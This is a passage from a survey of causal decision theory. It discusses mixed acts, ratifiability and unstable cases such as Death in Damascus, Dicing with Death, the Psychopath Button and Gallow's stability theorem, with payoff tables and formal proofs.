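Harper takes the idea of mixing from game theory, where many games have no stable solution unless the players randomize. Hardly anyone considers this a defect of game theory, and he sees no reason to consider it a defect of CDT. His rule is to choose, from the ratifiable acts, one with the highest causal expected utility. If no act is ratifiable even when mixed acts are allowed, he regards the case as pathological and accepts that CDT recommends nothing.

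Skyrms's shell game shows why Harper needs mixed acts. An agent picks one of three shells and keeps the money under it. An excellent predictor has already placed the money based on which shell he expects her to pick.

| | Predictor expects shell 1 | Predictor expects shell 2 | Predictor expects shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Pick shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Pick shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

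Shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, and it is worth ten cents at most. One of the other shells is better unless she is more than 99.86 percent sure that the predictor expects shell 1. If she could choose only pure acts, Harper's rule would therefore require her to choose shell 1, which is as silly as telling Gupta's smoker to abstain. But she can also pick shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictions of shells 2 and 3 have those same probabilities, each of these shells is worth about $73, and the mixed act is ratifiable.

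Harper uses the same method to answer an example from Reed Richter, who thought that unstable cases favor EDT. Two partners each choose A or B, and each expects the other to make the same choice. Each gets 10 if both choose A, 100 if they choose differently, and −1,000 if both choose B. Richter holds that one should play safe with A, although A is not ratifiable. Harper instead recommends choosing A with probability 0.9244. If both partners do this with independent randomizing devices, they both choose B about 0.6 percent of the time, and each can expect 16.8, more than the 10 they would each get if both chose A.

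Arntzenius also relies on mixed decisions but interprets them differently. As Soares and Levinstein explain, he holds that CDT ultimately determines only what an agent should believe about her acts, not which acts are rational. The man in Damascus should finish deliberating with a probability of 0.4995 that he will flee, but CDT doesn't determine where he should go.

Having that belief is different from choosing a mixed act. A man who can't make up his mind and finally leaves on a whim may have thought it 49.95 percent likely that he would leave, but he did not use a randomizing device to decide. Khan uses this distinction to separate two versions of the theory. In Skyrms's model the agent has only pure acts and can end up undecided between them, while in Joyce's she can also choose a mixed act if she has a suitable device.

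Harper says that an agent stuck at the stable point has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", so that if something forced him to choose, he would carry out the mixed act without needing a coin. Soares and Levinstein assume for the sake of their argument that a CDT agent flips a coin weighted to match her act probabilities. They justify this partly on the grounds that someone who often thought she was 50.05 percent likely to stay, and then stayed 90 percent of the time, would be badly calibrated. That is a good reason for her beliefs to match her behavior over many such choices, but not a reason to flip a coin in any one of them.

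### What Death can foresee

The value of randomizing depends on what Death can predict. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) distinguishes predictors who foresee which pure act a mixed act will lead to from those who foresee only the odds of each.

Suppose first that Death foresees how the coin will land. The man then dies wherever it sends him, and he wastes $1,000 whenever it sends him to Aleppo, so using the coin has an average result of −$499.50. By the ordinary calculation, he expects $499,500. Soares and Levinstein object that he will sometimes pay to flee while knowing that he will die anyway. According to CDT, he would have lived if he had stayed, but they call this "cold comfort" because he knows that he will die wherever he ends up.

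Now suppose that Death foresees the man's odds but not how the coin lands, and goes to Aleppo with the same probability as the man, independently of the coin. They end up in different cities almost exactly half the time, so the man really can expect $499,500 after the cost of fleeing.

Harper explicitly assumes that Death can foresee the mixture but not its outcome. Plommer thinks this spoils the story, because its point is that nobody can cheat Death, and a man who tossed a coin would have an even chance of escape.

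Even on Harper's assumption, the right odds depend on how Death responds to someone who randomizes. Harper treats the case as a game against an opponent who wants the man to do as badly as possible, and recommends even odds. In the present version, a fair coin gives the man an expectation of $499,500 whichever city Death is in. But deliberation stops at a 0.4995 probability of fleeing. If Death simply goes to the likelier city, a man who flees with that probability can be sure that Death is in Damascus. Fleeing for certain would then be worth $999,000, so the mixed act that matches his equilibrium beliefs would not be ratifiable. It is ratifiable only if Death chooses between the cities with odds that give staying and fleeing the same expected value.

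### Why choose the mixed act?

Suppose that Death cannot foresee the coin and that his odds are suitable. At the stable point, staying, fleeing and tossing a coin with any bias are each worth $499,500. CDT tells the man to maximize causal expected utility, but every option does that. Arbital's online explainer *Death in Damascus* observes that the theory needs an extra rule to select the mixed act that matches the man's beliefs.

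Game theory has the same problem. Gibbard, in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, finds it strange that in many games the only equilibrium requires a player to use a mixed strategy, choosing her move at random with particular odds, although expected utility gives her no reason to prefer those odds. If the mixed strategy is rational, so is each move it might select, and so is choosing among those moves with any other odds.

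Harper's requirement of ratifiability would supply the missing rule, but Joyce rejects it. He agrees that Mary has a ratifiable mixed act, provided that choosing it gives her no evidence about the lesion. In that case, her probability for the lesion stays at 0.25 after she decides on the mixed act. Shooting, refraining and the mixed act are then all still worth 0, so the mixed act has no advantage even on the supposition that she chooses it. Joyce thinks that giving it extra credit for being ratifiable would again be double counting.

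A defender of ratifiability might say that Mary at least won't want to back out of the mixed act. Joyce answers that she would have no reason to back out, but no reason to go through with it either. He grants that the mixed act might be an especially salient way of "picking", his term for selecting among equally good acts by a process that doesn't reflect any reason for the selection.

Joyce's position is consistent, but it gives mixed acts very little role. If Mary may simply shoot or refrain, she doesn't need to toss a coin. Harper's position does require mixed acts, along with a principle that can forbid an act with the highest causal expected utility. One could defend that principle by arguing that a rational choice should remain rational once the agent knows she has made it, but the principle isn't part of the instruction to choose the act with the best expected effects.

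### After the coin lands

Suppose the man tosses the coin and the result is that he should flee. He hasn't left yet, so he can still ignore it. If Death foresaw the result, the man should now be certain that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is then worth $1,000,000 to him and fleeing is worth −$1,000, so under CDT he should stay. But if he decides to stay, Death has presumably foreseen that too. Arbital similarly objects that an agent that randomizes internally will want to turn back as soon as it notices itself fleeing.

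The objection is weaker if Death could foresee only the odds. The coin's result then gives the man no evidence about where Death is, and the two cities remain tied, so he has no reason to disobey the coin, though he has no positive reason to obey it either. If thinking it over would make him predictable again, he would be wise to commit to the result at once.

Joyce's answer would depend on whether the agent can still revoke her decision. If she can't, later regret can't change what she does, and she had to choose using the beliefs she had beforehand. If she can, any lean toward one act sends her back to equilibrium. That explains why she ought to be undecided, but not how she ever acts. Plommer considers two possibilities. The agent might keep her equilibrium beliefs until it is too late to turn back, which is implausible if she can already see her hand moving toward the button. Or she might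 have to be resolute and carry out an act that now looks worse to her than the alternative.

### Plommer's objection to the calculation

Plommer mainly objects that the ordinary calculation gives mixed acts the wrong value. Skyrms and Arntzenius value a mixed act at the weighted average of its component acts' values. Plommer uses a bet about pets to show how such averages can fail.

Someone is about to adopt two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are the same species and equally likely to be cats or dogs. A friend proposes a $100 bet on Tim's species, in which the new owner must bet on dog if Tom is a cat and on cat if Tom is a dog. The owner is certain to lose $100, even though a simple bet on either species has an expected value of zero, and so does the average of the two. The average is misleading because the brothers' species determines both which bet he makes and whether he wins it.

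A coin whose result Death has foreseen is like the friend's bet. The man has about an even chance of surviving if he goes straight to Aleppo, by his equilibrium beliefs, and about an even chance if he stays. But if he tosses the coin, it will send him to whichever city Death is in. For a mixed act $M$ that leads to fleeing with probability $f$, Plommer's formula gives

$$U(M\mid M)=f\,U(\text{flee}\mid\text{flee})+(1-f)\,U(\text{stay}\mid\text{stay})=-1{,}000f.$$

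Here $U(\text{flee}\mid\text{flee})$ is the value of fleeing, supposing that the man flees. At $f=0.4995$ the mixed act is worth −$499.50, and the ordinary formula overstates its value by almost half a million dollars.

Plommer's result also follows from a complete list of the causal states. The man can't influence where Death is or how the coin would land. If Death has foreseen the landing, only states in which the coin leads the man to Death have any probability. The ordinary formula treats the coin and Death's location as independent, which is false in this version of the story.

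So no mixed act is ratifiable here, because at least one pure act looks better than mixing, whatever odds the man chooses. Assuming he will mix, fleeing outright beats mixing by $999,000 times his chance of staying, and staying outright beats it by $1,001,000 times his chance of fleeing.

Plommer thinks the man should still end up with the beliefs that Arntzenius and Joyce recommend, and tentatively accepts Joyce's reason for them. But Arntzenius also hoped that mixed decisions would let a rational agent avoid foreseeable regret, and in these cases they don't. Joyce's claim that any mixed act is permissible also fails. Oddly, the man may go to either city but may not let a coin choose between them, because he thinks that tossing the coin is sure to kill him and that walking to Aleppo might not. He thinks this even though he knows that Death has foreseen the walk as well.

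The objection is less convincing for medical cases. Plommer applies it to the Psychopath Button, using payoffs of −100 if Paul is a psychopath and presses, 10 if he isn't and presses, and 0 if he refrains. In equilibrium Paul presses with probability 1/22. This mixed act is worth 0 by the ordinary formula and about −4.3 by Plommer's. One might reply that the roll of a die can't be a sign of psychopathy. Plommer answers that pressing would then no longer be evidence about Paul's mental health, which contradicts the description of the case. But the description may cover only people who choose to press. Paul can consistently believe that choosing to press is a sign of psychopathy and that pressing because of a die roll is not.

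### Dicing with Death

Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses randomizing as an objection to CDT. The man can go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus for free, or he can pay a small fee to let a coin decide. Death predicts the man's choice very reliably, including whether he will pay for the coin, but cannot predict how the coin will land. Choosing either city himself means almost certain death, while paying for the coin cuts the risk to one half.

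Let survival be worth 10, death 0 and the fee $d$, and let $p$ be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Then

$$U(\text{Aleppo})=10p,\qquad U(\text{Damascus})=10(1-p),\qquad U(\text{coin})=5-d.$$

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The coin is therefore never the best option, whatever the man believes and however small the fee. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse to pay.

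Schwarz replies in a 2017 blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He first points out that CDT doesn't tell the man to settle on either city. It seems instead to leave him evenly undecided, and something other than deliberation must then break the tie. How well he does depends on whether Death can predict that tie-breaker. Schwarz compares the average results of the two theories:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
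|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | 5 | 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 | 5 − *d* |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, because an undecided man gets the benefit of randomizing without paying for it. Ahmed's objection applies only in the third row, where Death can predict the tie-breaker but not the coin.

On a closer look, Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision in that row. If Death can foresee how the man's indecision will end, being undecided means certain death, and going straight to either city looks better. This is the same failure of averaging that Plommer identified. But being certain of going to Aleppo, or of going to Damascus, isn't stable either. And if the man is certain that he will buy the coin, going straight to a city looks slightly better, because it offers the same even chance without the fee.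 So this case has no equilibrium, and the proof that one always exists doesn't cover it.

Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but thinks it has some intuitive appeal. Suppose buying the coin means losing both arms. EDT still recommends buying it if the man would rather have an even chance of living without arms than face near-certain death. Yet once he is confident that he will buy it, he should think that Death is equally likely to be in either city, and walking to Aleppo seems much better. Perhaps people favor the coin only because they assume that some option must be rational. Schwarz suggests that CDT may give no recommendation here, or that it may need a further rule for choosing among unstable states. If that rule ranked them by expected utility, deciding to buy the coin would rank highest.

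*On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018, a preprint that went online in 2025) defends CDT more directly. Lu argues, among other things, that the man shouldn't pay for randomness he can produce himself, in his head or by tossing his own coin. This argument works only if Death can't predict the results of those methods, and Ahmed's case assumes that he can.

Lu also questions whether that assumption makes sense. At equilibrium the man has no reason to go to one city over the other, so his final move looks random even to him. Death might extrapolate from the man's past behavior, but the man has never faced a choice like this. Death might instead simulate his reasoning, but the simulation would reach the same tie. Lu grants that there may be other explanations. For example, a tie-breaker can look random to the man and still be predictable to someone who knows enough about his brain. Soares and Levinstein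 call a coin of this kind pseudo-random.

Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of them. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of the shot but leaves a small scar. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements just before the kick. The gadget deprives him of the information he needs, so CDT recommends using it. In the second case, the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget is useless in this case, and that people want to buy Ahmed's coin because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

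That may explain some people's intuitions. But the second goalkeeper still saves 99 percent of the kicks that players aim for themselves, and if he can't foresee what the gadget will do, players who use it score half the time. Someone can understand that the goalkeeper's eyes are closed and still want to buy the coin. Lu accepts that causal agents will do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and free randomizing is unavailable, but says, as causal theorists do about Newcomb's problem, that rationality only requires doing as well as one can in a bad situation. That defense is weaker here because neither city is better than the coin in every state, whereas two-boxing yields more than one-boxing whatever the opaque box contains. If Death is in Damascus and the coin would send the man to Aleppo, he survives by buying the coin and dies if he stays in Damascus.

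## Whether changing advice is a defect, and what stability costs

Some causal theorists add self-updating or mixed acts to CDT so that its advice will stop changing. Armendt thinks changing advice is harmless, which would make these additions unnecessary. Other philosophers, including Gallow, think it is such a serious fault that they have built theories whose advice never depends on what the agent expects to do. But Gallow has also proved that any plausible theory of this kind must give up a principle that CDT satisfies.

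### Permissions that lapse when used

Gallow illustrates the complaint with a variant of Egan's time traveler. One of two Roman generals has orders to burn the library of Alexandria, and the time traveler can stop only one of them. She knows from history that the library burned. So if she stops the general on the left, the one on the right must have had the orders, and stopping that one instead would have saved the library. The same reasoning applies in reverse if she stops the general on the right.

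Gallow calls a choice between two acts self-frustrating if the agent knows that, whichever she chooses, the other would have made things better. In such a choice, as in Death in Damascus, CDT recommends whichever act she expects not to choose, so the recommendation no longer holds once she follows it. Gallow holds that if an act is a rational choice, anyone who chooses it chooses rationally, so an act that stops being permitted whenever someone chooses it was not really permitted.

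He makes a matching complaint about CDT's prohibitions. A choice between two acts is self-reinforcing if the agent knows that whichever act she chooses will have a better outcome than the other would have had. If she expects to choose one act, CDT can forbid the other. But if she does the forbidden act anyway, she learns that she is doing it, and CDT then permits it.

Armendt denies that CDT retracts anything. He treats the later advice as an update based on new information. An adviser who wavers for no apparent reason is annoying, but there is nothing wrong with one who changes his advice because relevant news keeps arriving. Armendt admits, though, that the client will stop listening at some point.

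The comparison fits the time traveler less well, because all she has learned is that she is doing what CDT recommended. An adviser who knew that his advice would become bad as soon as his client took it would have a reason not to give it. Armendt could answer that any other advice would have the same flaw. That seems right about the two generals, where neither act still looks best once she has chosen it, so perhaps the fault is in her situation. The answer is weaker when one act does still look best once chosen.

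### Accepting the verdict on the button

A bolder defense is to accept that Paul, who is fairly sure he is not a psychopath, should press the button that kills all psychopaths. On this view, critics have little besides intuition against pressing, and causal theorists who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend pressing in the same way. Paul can't influence whether he is a psychopath, just as Newcomb's agent can't influence what is in the opaque box. In both cases the act is evidence of something bad that is already settled, and causal theorists have always said that such evidence is no reason against an act.

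This is a good answer to anyone who objects to pressing only because it is bad news. But two-boxing is still $1,000 better than one-boxing once the agent learns that the opaque box is empty, whereas pressing is much worse for Paul than refraining once he learns that he is a psychopath.

Ahmed, usually a critic of CDT, defends it here on other grounds. In *Push the Button* (published online in 2022), he argues that if intuition is right about Egan's case, then preferences in another case must violate transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ also prefer $A$ to $C$. He finds such a violation untenable and concludes that CDT stands, though his argument doesn't make pressing look any less reckless.

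### Treating options as intentions

*Intentions and instability* (Bales 2018) keeps the causal formula but treats an agent's options as the intentions she could form. One reason, which comes from Brian Hedden, is that people can be wrong about which acts they can carry out, but they plausibly know which decisions they can make.

An agent who has formed an intention will act on it unless she reconsiders and changes her mind. Bales follows Michael Bratman and Richard Holton in treating reconsideration as mostly a matter of habit, and suggests a rule of thumb for rational habits. The agent should reconsider if far more seems to be at stake now than did when she formed the intention, and should not if far less does. If the stakes seem similar, she may do either. For example, a man who resolves while sober not to drive after drinking should not reopen the question when he is drunk, because he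 earlier thought his life was at stake and now sees only a minor inconvenience.

Bales applies this to a version of Egan's case in which Lil's button destroys all androids and only an android would be likely to press it. Getting rid of the androids is worth 5 to her and dying is worth −100. She starts out 99 percent sure that she is human, so

$$U(\text{press})=0.01(-95)+0.99(5)=4,\qquad U(\text{refrain})=0.$$

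She forms the intention to press. This makes her 99 percent sure that she is an android, and keeping the intention is now worth $0.99(-95)+0.01(5)=-94$. Her life is at stake, which matters far more to her than the androids did, so she reconsiders and decides to refrain. If she then concludes that she is human, only the androids' survival is at stake. That matters much less to her than her life, so she doesn't reconsider again, and she refrains.

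If Lil can foresee all this, she won't intend to press even briefly, because she knows she would end up refraining anyway and would have wasted some effort. Bales counts this as an advantage over Joyce's account, on which she may either press or refrain.

One might object that a change in Lil's beliefs shouldn't lead her to reconsider if she foresaw it. Bales replies with the example of a young boy who finds girls unpleasant, learns that older boys lose this attitude, and resolves never to date. Years later he should obviously reconsider, even though he foresaw the change, because he now thinks that by never dating he would miss a fundamental part of life.

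The proposal gives the verdict that Egan wanted, but mostly because of the habit. Once Lil intends to refrain and thinks she is human, the causal formula again favors pressing, and she avoids that conclusion only by not applying the formula. Bales thinks this is legitimate because CDT evaluates decisions, and people seldom decide whether to reconsider. The proposal helps less in Death in Damascus. The man's life is at stake both when he forms an intention and when he might abandon it, so the rule allows him either to keep the intention or to reconsider it.

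### Decisions that reinforce themselves

Self-reinforcing decisions raise a different problem for CDT, because they have too many stable answers. Gallow's example assumes that only the well-being of actual people counts toward how good an outcome is. A woman must choose which of two embryos to fertilize, and either would develop into someone with a life worth living. If she fertilizes the left one, only the person it becomes is actual, so the outcome is better than if she had fertilized the right one. If she fertilizes the right one, the same reasoning supports that choice.

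Let a life worth living count for 1, and let $p$ be her probability of choosing the left embryo. Choosing left is then worth $p$ to her, and choosing right is worth $1-p$. She is in equilibrium if she is certain of choosing left, certain of choosing right, or evenly divided. If she starts evenly divided and then leans slightly to the left, the left embryo becomes the better choice, which makes her lean further. On Skyrms's and Joyce's accounts, she will therefore become certain of choosing whichever embryo she first leaned toward, even if she had no reason to lean that way.

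Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, shows how this can affect what an agent ends up with. Someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that he would go. She left nothing in the other town. If $s$ is his probability of going and we treat the predictor as perfect, then

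$$U(\text{Hoboken})=10(1-s),\qquad U(\text{Secaucus})=15s.$$

The two towns are worth the same at $s=0.4$. He has been collecting $10 a month in Hoboken for years, so he starts with $s=0.25$, which makes staying worth $7.50 and going worth $3.75. Under the Bayesian rule that Mary used earlier, his probability of going falls quickly. For someone who starts at $s=0.5$, it rises.

| Round | Probability of going, starting at 0.25 | Probability of going, starting at 0.5 |
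|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.771 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.945 |

They face the same predictor and the same prizes, but one ends up with $10 and the other with $15. The first man's deliberation always moves toward the act that looks better at the moment, and it never takes him through the less promising beliefs between 0.25 and 0.4. Fusco thinks this restriction is unnecessary and would permit any ratifiable act. He may then ride to Secaucus, and by the time he is nearly there he will be confident that he chose well. Under Fusco's version his starting point no longer limits him, but he is also permitted to settle for the $10.

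### Three Doors

Gallow's Three Doors is a simpler case in which the starting point matters. An agent must choose one of three doors and is certain that a predictor has correctly foreseen her choice.

| | Predicted $P$ | Predicted $Q$ | Predicted $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose $P$ | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Choose $Q$ | $0 | $0 | $101 |
| Choose $X$ | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

She thinks she is very likely to choose $X$. $P$ is worth $100 to her, and $Q$ is worth $101x$ dollars, where $x$ is her probability of choosing $X$. CDT therefore recommends $Q$ if $x$ is greater than 100/101, or about 99.01 percent. But if she takes this advice, she is certain to get nothing.

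Gallow thinks she should reason as follows. The worst she can get from $P$ or $Q$ is better than the best she can get from $X$, so she shouldn't choose $X$. As long as she doesn't choose $X$, there is $100 behind $P$ and nothing behind $Q$, so she should choose $P$. CDT doesn't endorse this reasoning when she is nearly certain of choosing $X$, although it would recommend $P$ if someone took $X$ away.

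Joyce can answer that once the agent sees that $X$ is the worst option, she should become less confident that she will choose it. As soon as $x$ falls below 99.01 percent, CDT recommends $P$, and further deliberation makes her certain of $P$. Armendt's account doesn't require her to deliberate that far. If she has to act on her first beliefs, CDT recommends $Q$, and Armendt can say only that $Q$ was the better choice given those beliefs. $P$ is the only ratifiable act in this case, so he can't reply that every other recommendation would have had the same flaw.

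A causal theorist might still ask why removing $X$ should make no difference. Without $X$, the agent has no reason to think that there is money behind $Q$, so the choice between $P$ and $Q$ alone differs from the original choice in more than the number of doors. Gallow makes a similar argument in *Escaping the Cycle* about another decision in which CDT appears to let an irrelevant option affect the ranking of the others. He argues that causal theorists can avoid that result if they are more careful about what counts as part of a larger decision.

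### Why stability conflicts with the Sure Thing Principle

Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it can give a transitive ranking of all an agent's acts using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. The ranking doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to choose each act, so the theory's advice can't change when those probabilities do. EDT is stable in this sense, but orthodox CDT is not.

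His theorem concerns a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, no money will change hands, so taking the bet and refusing it are then equally rational. The principle lets you ignore that possibility and ask only whether the bet is a good one supposing that the world survives. In general, if you can't influence whether $E$ is true, and $A$ and $B$ are equally rational supposing that $E$ is false, then $A$ is at least as rational as $B$ exactly when $A$ is at least as rational as $B$ supposing that $E$ is true.

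CDT satisfies this principle because its weights don't depend on the act. If $\Delta_E$ is the amount by which $A$'s expected utility exceeds $B$'s supposing $E$, then

$$U(A)-U(B)=P(E)\,\Delta_E+P(\neg E)\,\Delta_{\neg E}.$$

When $\Delta_{\neg E}$ is zero, only $E$ can make a difference to the ranking.

Gallow needs two further assumptions. The weaker one is that an act is irrational if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of every other act. He calls such an act universally uniformly dominated, and $X$ in Three Doors is an example. Evidentialists can accept this assumption too, because it does not rule out one-boxing. One-boxing is worse than two-boxing in each state, but its best outcome, a million dollars, is better than the worst outcome of two-boxing.

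The other assumption, Risk Neutrality, is that an agent who is neither averse to risk nor fond of it should treat an expected amount like a guaranteed amount. In Newcomb's problem with an 80 percent reliable predictor, taking the extra $1,000 has an expected value of $201,000 supposing that the agent takes it and $801,000 supposing that she refuses it. Refusing it is worth $1,000 less in each case. In a second problem, a perfect predictor puts these amounts in two boxes, depending on which box she predicts the agent will choose. Under Risk Neutrality, a stable theory must rank the acts the same way in both problems. Its ranking can therefore depend only on the expected value of each act under each supposition about which act the agent chooses.

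Gallow then assumes that some stable theory satisfies all three requirements and applies it to the following problem, where $\delta$ is a small positive number.

| | $K_0$ | $K_A$ | $K_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $A$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of $B$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of the state given $A$ | $\delta$ | $1-\delta$ | 0 |
| Probability of the state given $B$ | $\delta$ | 0 | $1-\delta$ |

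Multiplying values by probabilities gives a matrix of conditional expected values. The rows correspond to $A$ and $B$. The left column gives their expected values conditional on the agent choosing $A$, and the right column gives them conditional on her choosing $B$.

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}\delta&1\\1-\delta&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad N=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ describes the whole problem and $N$ describes what is left of it supposing that $K_0$ is false. The proof runs as follows:

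1. Supposing $K_0$, $A$ yields 1 and $B$ yields 0. $B$ is universally uniformly dominated, so $A$ is more rational.
2. Supposing that $K_0$ is false, the matrix is $N$. Swapping the names of the acts leaves $N$ unchanged, so a theory with no other information must rank $A$ and $B$ equally.
3. By the Sure Thing Principle, $A$ is therefore more rational than $B$ in the whole problem. So the theory must rank $A$ above $B$ whenever the matrix is $M$.
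4. The principle also allows us to rescale either column of a matrix without affecting the ranking, by multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant.
5. Subtract $\delta$ from the left column of $M$ and divide the result by $1-2\delta$. This turns $M$ into $N$, so $A$ must be more rational than $B$ when the matrix is $N$. But by step 2 they are equally rational, which is a contradiction.

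To justify step 4, we add to a problem a new state in which every act yields the same amount $\beta$. The state has probability $1-\alpha$ if the agent chooses $A$ and zero if she chooses $B$. Each entry $x$ in the left column then becomes $\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\beta$. Her choice makes no difference in the new state, so she can ignore it by the Sure Thing Principle, and the ranking must stay the same. Repeating this with different numbers yields all the rescalings that the proof needs.

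Stability causes the trouble because a theory that ignores act probabilities has to compare the numbers in one column with those in the other, and rescaling the columns separately makes those comparisons meaningless.

Weakening the Sure Thing Principle doesn't help much. Suppose it applies only when $A$ and $B$ have the same outcome whenever $E$ is false. Gallow derives another contradiction if we also assume that removing a universally uniformly dominated act never makes a rational act irrational. He begins with three symmetrical acts, so a stable theory must rank them equally. He then discards a state in which $A$ and $B$ have the same outcome. This makes the third act universally uniformly dominated, so he removes it too. Whichever remaining act the agent supposes she chooses, $A$ is worth at most 2/5 and $B$ at least 3/5. The theory must still call them equally rational, although $A$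 is now universally uniformly dominated.

### Which premise to reject

Step 2 does not hold for orthodox CDT, because when the matrix is $N$, the theory ranks the two acts equally only if the agent thinks she is equally likely to do either. Someone who agrees with Armendt can therefore keep the Sure Thing Principle and accept that the theory's advice changes.

Causal theorists who require deliberation to reach equilibrium are in a weaker position. Gallow notes that Skyrms's and Joyce's theories are not stable, since their advice can depend on initial act probabilities, yet they still violate the Sure Thing Principle. When $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent in the whole problem reaches equilibrium with a probability of about 0.56 for $A$, and both acts are then worth 0.5. The acts also tie at the equilibrium she reaches supposing that $K_0$ is false. But $A$ is better supposing $K_0$, so the principle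 requires $A$ to be better overall rather than tied.

A defender could say that the principle still holds as long as the agent's beliefs stay fixed. On her equilibrium beliefs, $B$ is slightly better supposing that $K_0$ is false, and this exactly offsets $A$'s advantage in $K_0$. The two acts tie on that supposition only if she deliberates again and reaches a new equilibrium. This reply is reasonable, but it means she can't break a decision into parts, deliberate about each one, and trust the results to fit together.

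One could also reject Gallow's premise, Risk Neutrality, because it replaces a fallible predictor with a perfect one, and some philosophers doubt that an agent who faces a perfect predictor has a real choice. This objection is better than pointing out that many people are cautious, which doesn't refute a premise that applies only to risk-neutral agents.

Risk aversion matters more for the intuitions that make people want a stable theory. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that CDT wrongly recommends a risky act in some unstable cases where a safe act is available. Solomon (2025) replies in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the risky act only if we assume risk neutrality. A risk-averse version of CDT can recommend the safe act, and anyone who thinks risk aversion is irrational has a general reason to distrust the intuition that the safe act is right.

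A theorist might instead deny that a theory must rank every act. Such a theory might recommend only states of indecision in unstable problems, like the one in which Schwarz leaves Paul in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*. It would then not be stable on Gallow's definition, so his theorem wouldn't apply to it.

### The stable causal rivals

Philosophers who want both stability and two-boxing usually reject the Sure Thing Principle. Ralph Wedgwood (2013), Gallow (2020), David James Barnett (2022) and Abelard Podgorski (2022) have all proposed theories of this kind. The common idea is to judge an act by how it compares with the alternatives on the supposition that the agent chooses it. With two acts, a simple version gives each act the score

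$$S(A)=EV(A\mid A)-EV(B\mid A),$$

where $EV(B\mid A)$ is the expected value of $B$ supposing that the agent chooses $A$. She then picks the act with the higher score.

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing scores −1,000. In Murder Lesion, shooting scores about −16.7 and refraining about −7.9, so Mary should refrain. This rule agrees with Egan's intuitions in both cases, which is a large part of its appeal. It also implies that Fusco's man should go to Secaucus whatever he expected at first, since going scores 15 and staying scores 10. When fleeing costs the man in Damascus $1,000, staying scores −999,000 and fleeing scores −1,001,000, so he should stay.

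The theories differ in how they describe the comparison and how they extend it to larger sets of acts. Wedgwood measures each act against a benchmark for each state. Gallow counts in an act's favor only the news that it will improve the world, not the news that the world is already good. Barnett treats ratifiability as a matter of degree, so one unratifiable act can be better than another. Podgorski compares acts in pairs, as in a tournament.

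Such theories give up the Sure Thing Principle. Suppose that fleeing Damascus carries no penalty and that Death is a perfect predictor. Survival is worth 10, and whichever city the man chooses, he would have survived in the other, so each city scores −10 and they tie. Now suppose that fleeing would be a sign, though not a cause, of a plague that will kill him in either city. The plague is 50 percent likely if he flees and certain not to occur if he stays. His choice makes no difference if there is a plague, so by the Sure Thing Principle he should ignore it, and the cities should still tie. But staying still scores −10, while fleeing now scores −5 because it is a sign that his choice doesn't matter: if he flees, there is an even chance that staying wouldn't have saved him either.

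This looks like the reasoning that causal theorists reject in Newcomb's problem. *Loopy Decisions* calls the four theories "Hindsight Decision Theory" and argues that the Newcomb objection to EDT is just as strong against them. It proposes keeping CDT and avoiding instability by restricting what counts as an option. The plague case gives some support to its objection, although the four theories do take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their defenders can say that it matters to the man how much worse his choice is than the alternative, and that the plague affects this difference even though he can't influence the plague.

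### Betting on the laws of nature

Fusco also finds a use for the fact that CDT's advice depends on act probabilities. Adam Elga (2022), building on work by Ahmed, posed a dilemma about determinism for causal theorists. An agent is confident in $D$, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. In one bet, she wins a prize if she raises her hand and $D$ is true, or if she keeps it down and $D$ is false. It seems she should raise it.

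The other bet is a Newcomb problem. Let $H$ be the claim that the initial state of the universe was such that, under $D$, she would raise her hand. She receives a large sum if $H$ is true, whatever she does, and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. She can't influence the distant past, so a causal theorist will tell her to keep it down.

Elga proves that no single set of probabilities supports both choices. Let $P_r$ be the probabilities she uses to evaluate raising her hand and $P_k$ those she uses to evaluate keeping it down. Then the two choices would require

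$$P_r(D)\le P_r(H)\le P_k(H)\le P_k(\neg D)<P_r(D),$$

which is impossible. Supposing that she raises her hand, $D$ can be true only if $H$ is, which gives the first inequality. The second must hold if she is to keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem however small the bonus is. Supposing that she keeps her hand down, $H$ can be true only if $D$ is false, which gives the third. The last must hold if she is to raise her hand in the other bet.

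Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. The agent may start with the same probabilities in both problems, but the prizes affect what she expects to do, and this changes her probability for $H$. By the time she acts, she is using different probabilities in each problem.

For example, suppose the man in Hoboken faces a separate problem in which another predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she expected him to stay, and $5 is waiting for him in Secaucus. Going gets him $5 more than staying, whatever she predicted. If he starts with a 25 percent probability of going, Skyrms's version of CDT has him stay in the original problem and go in this one.

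If he faces both problems at once, the prizes add up:

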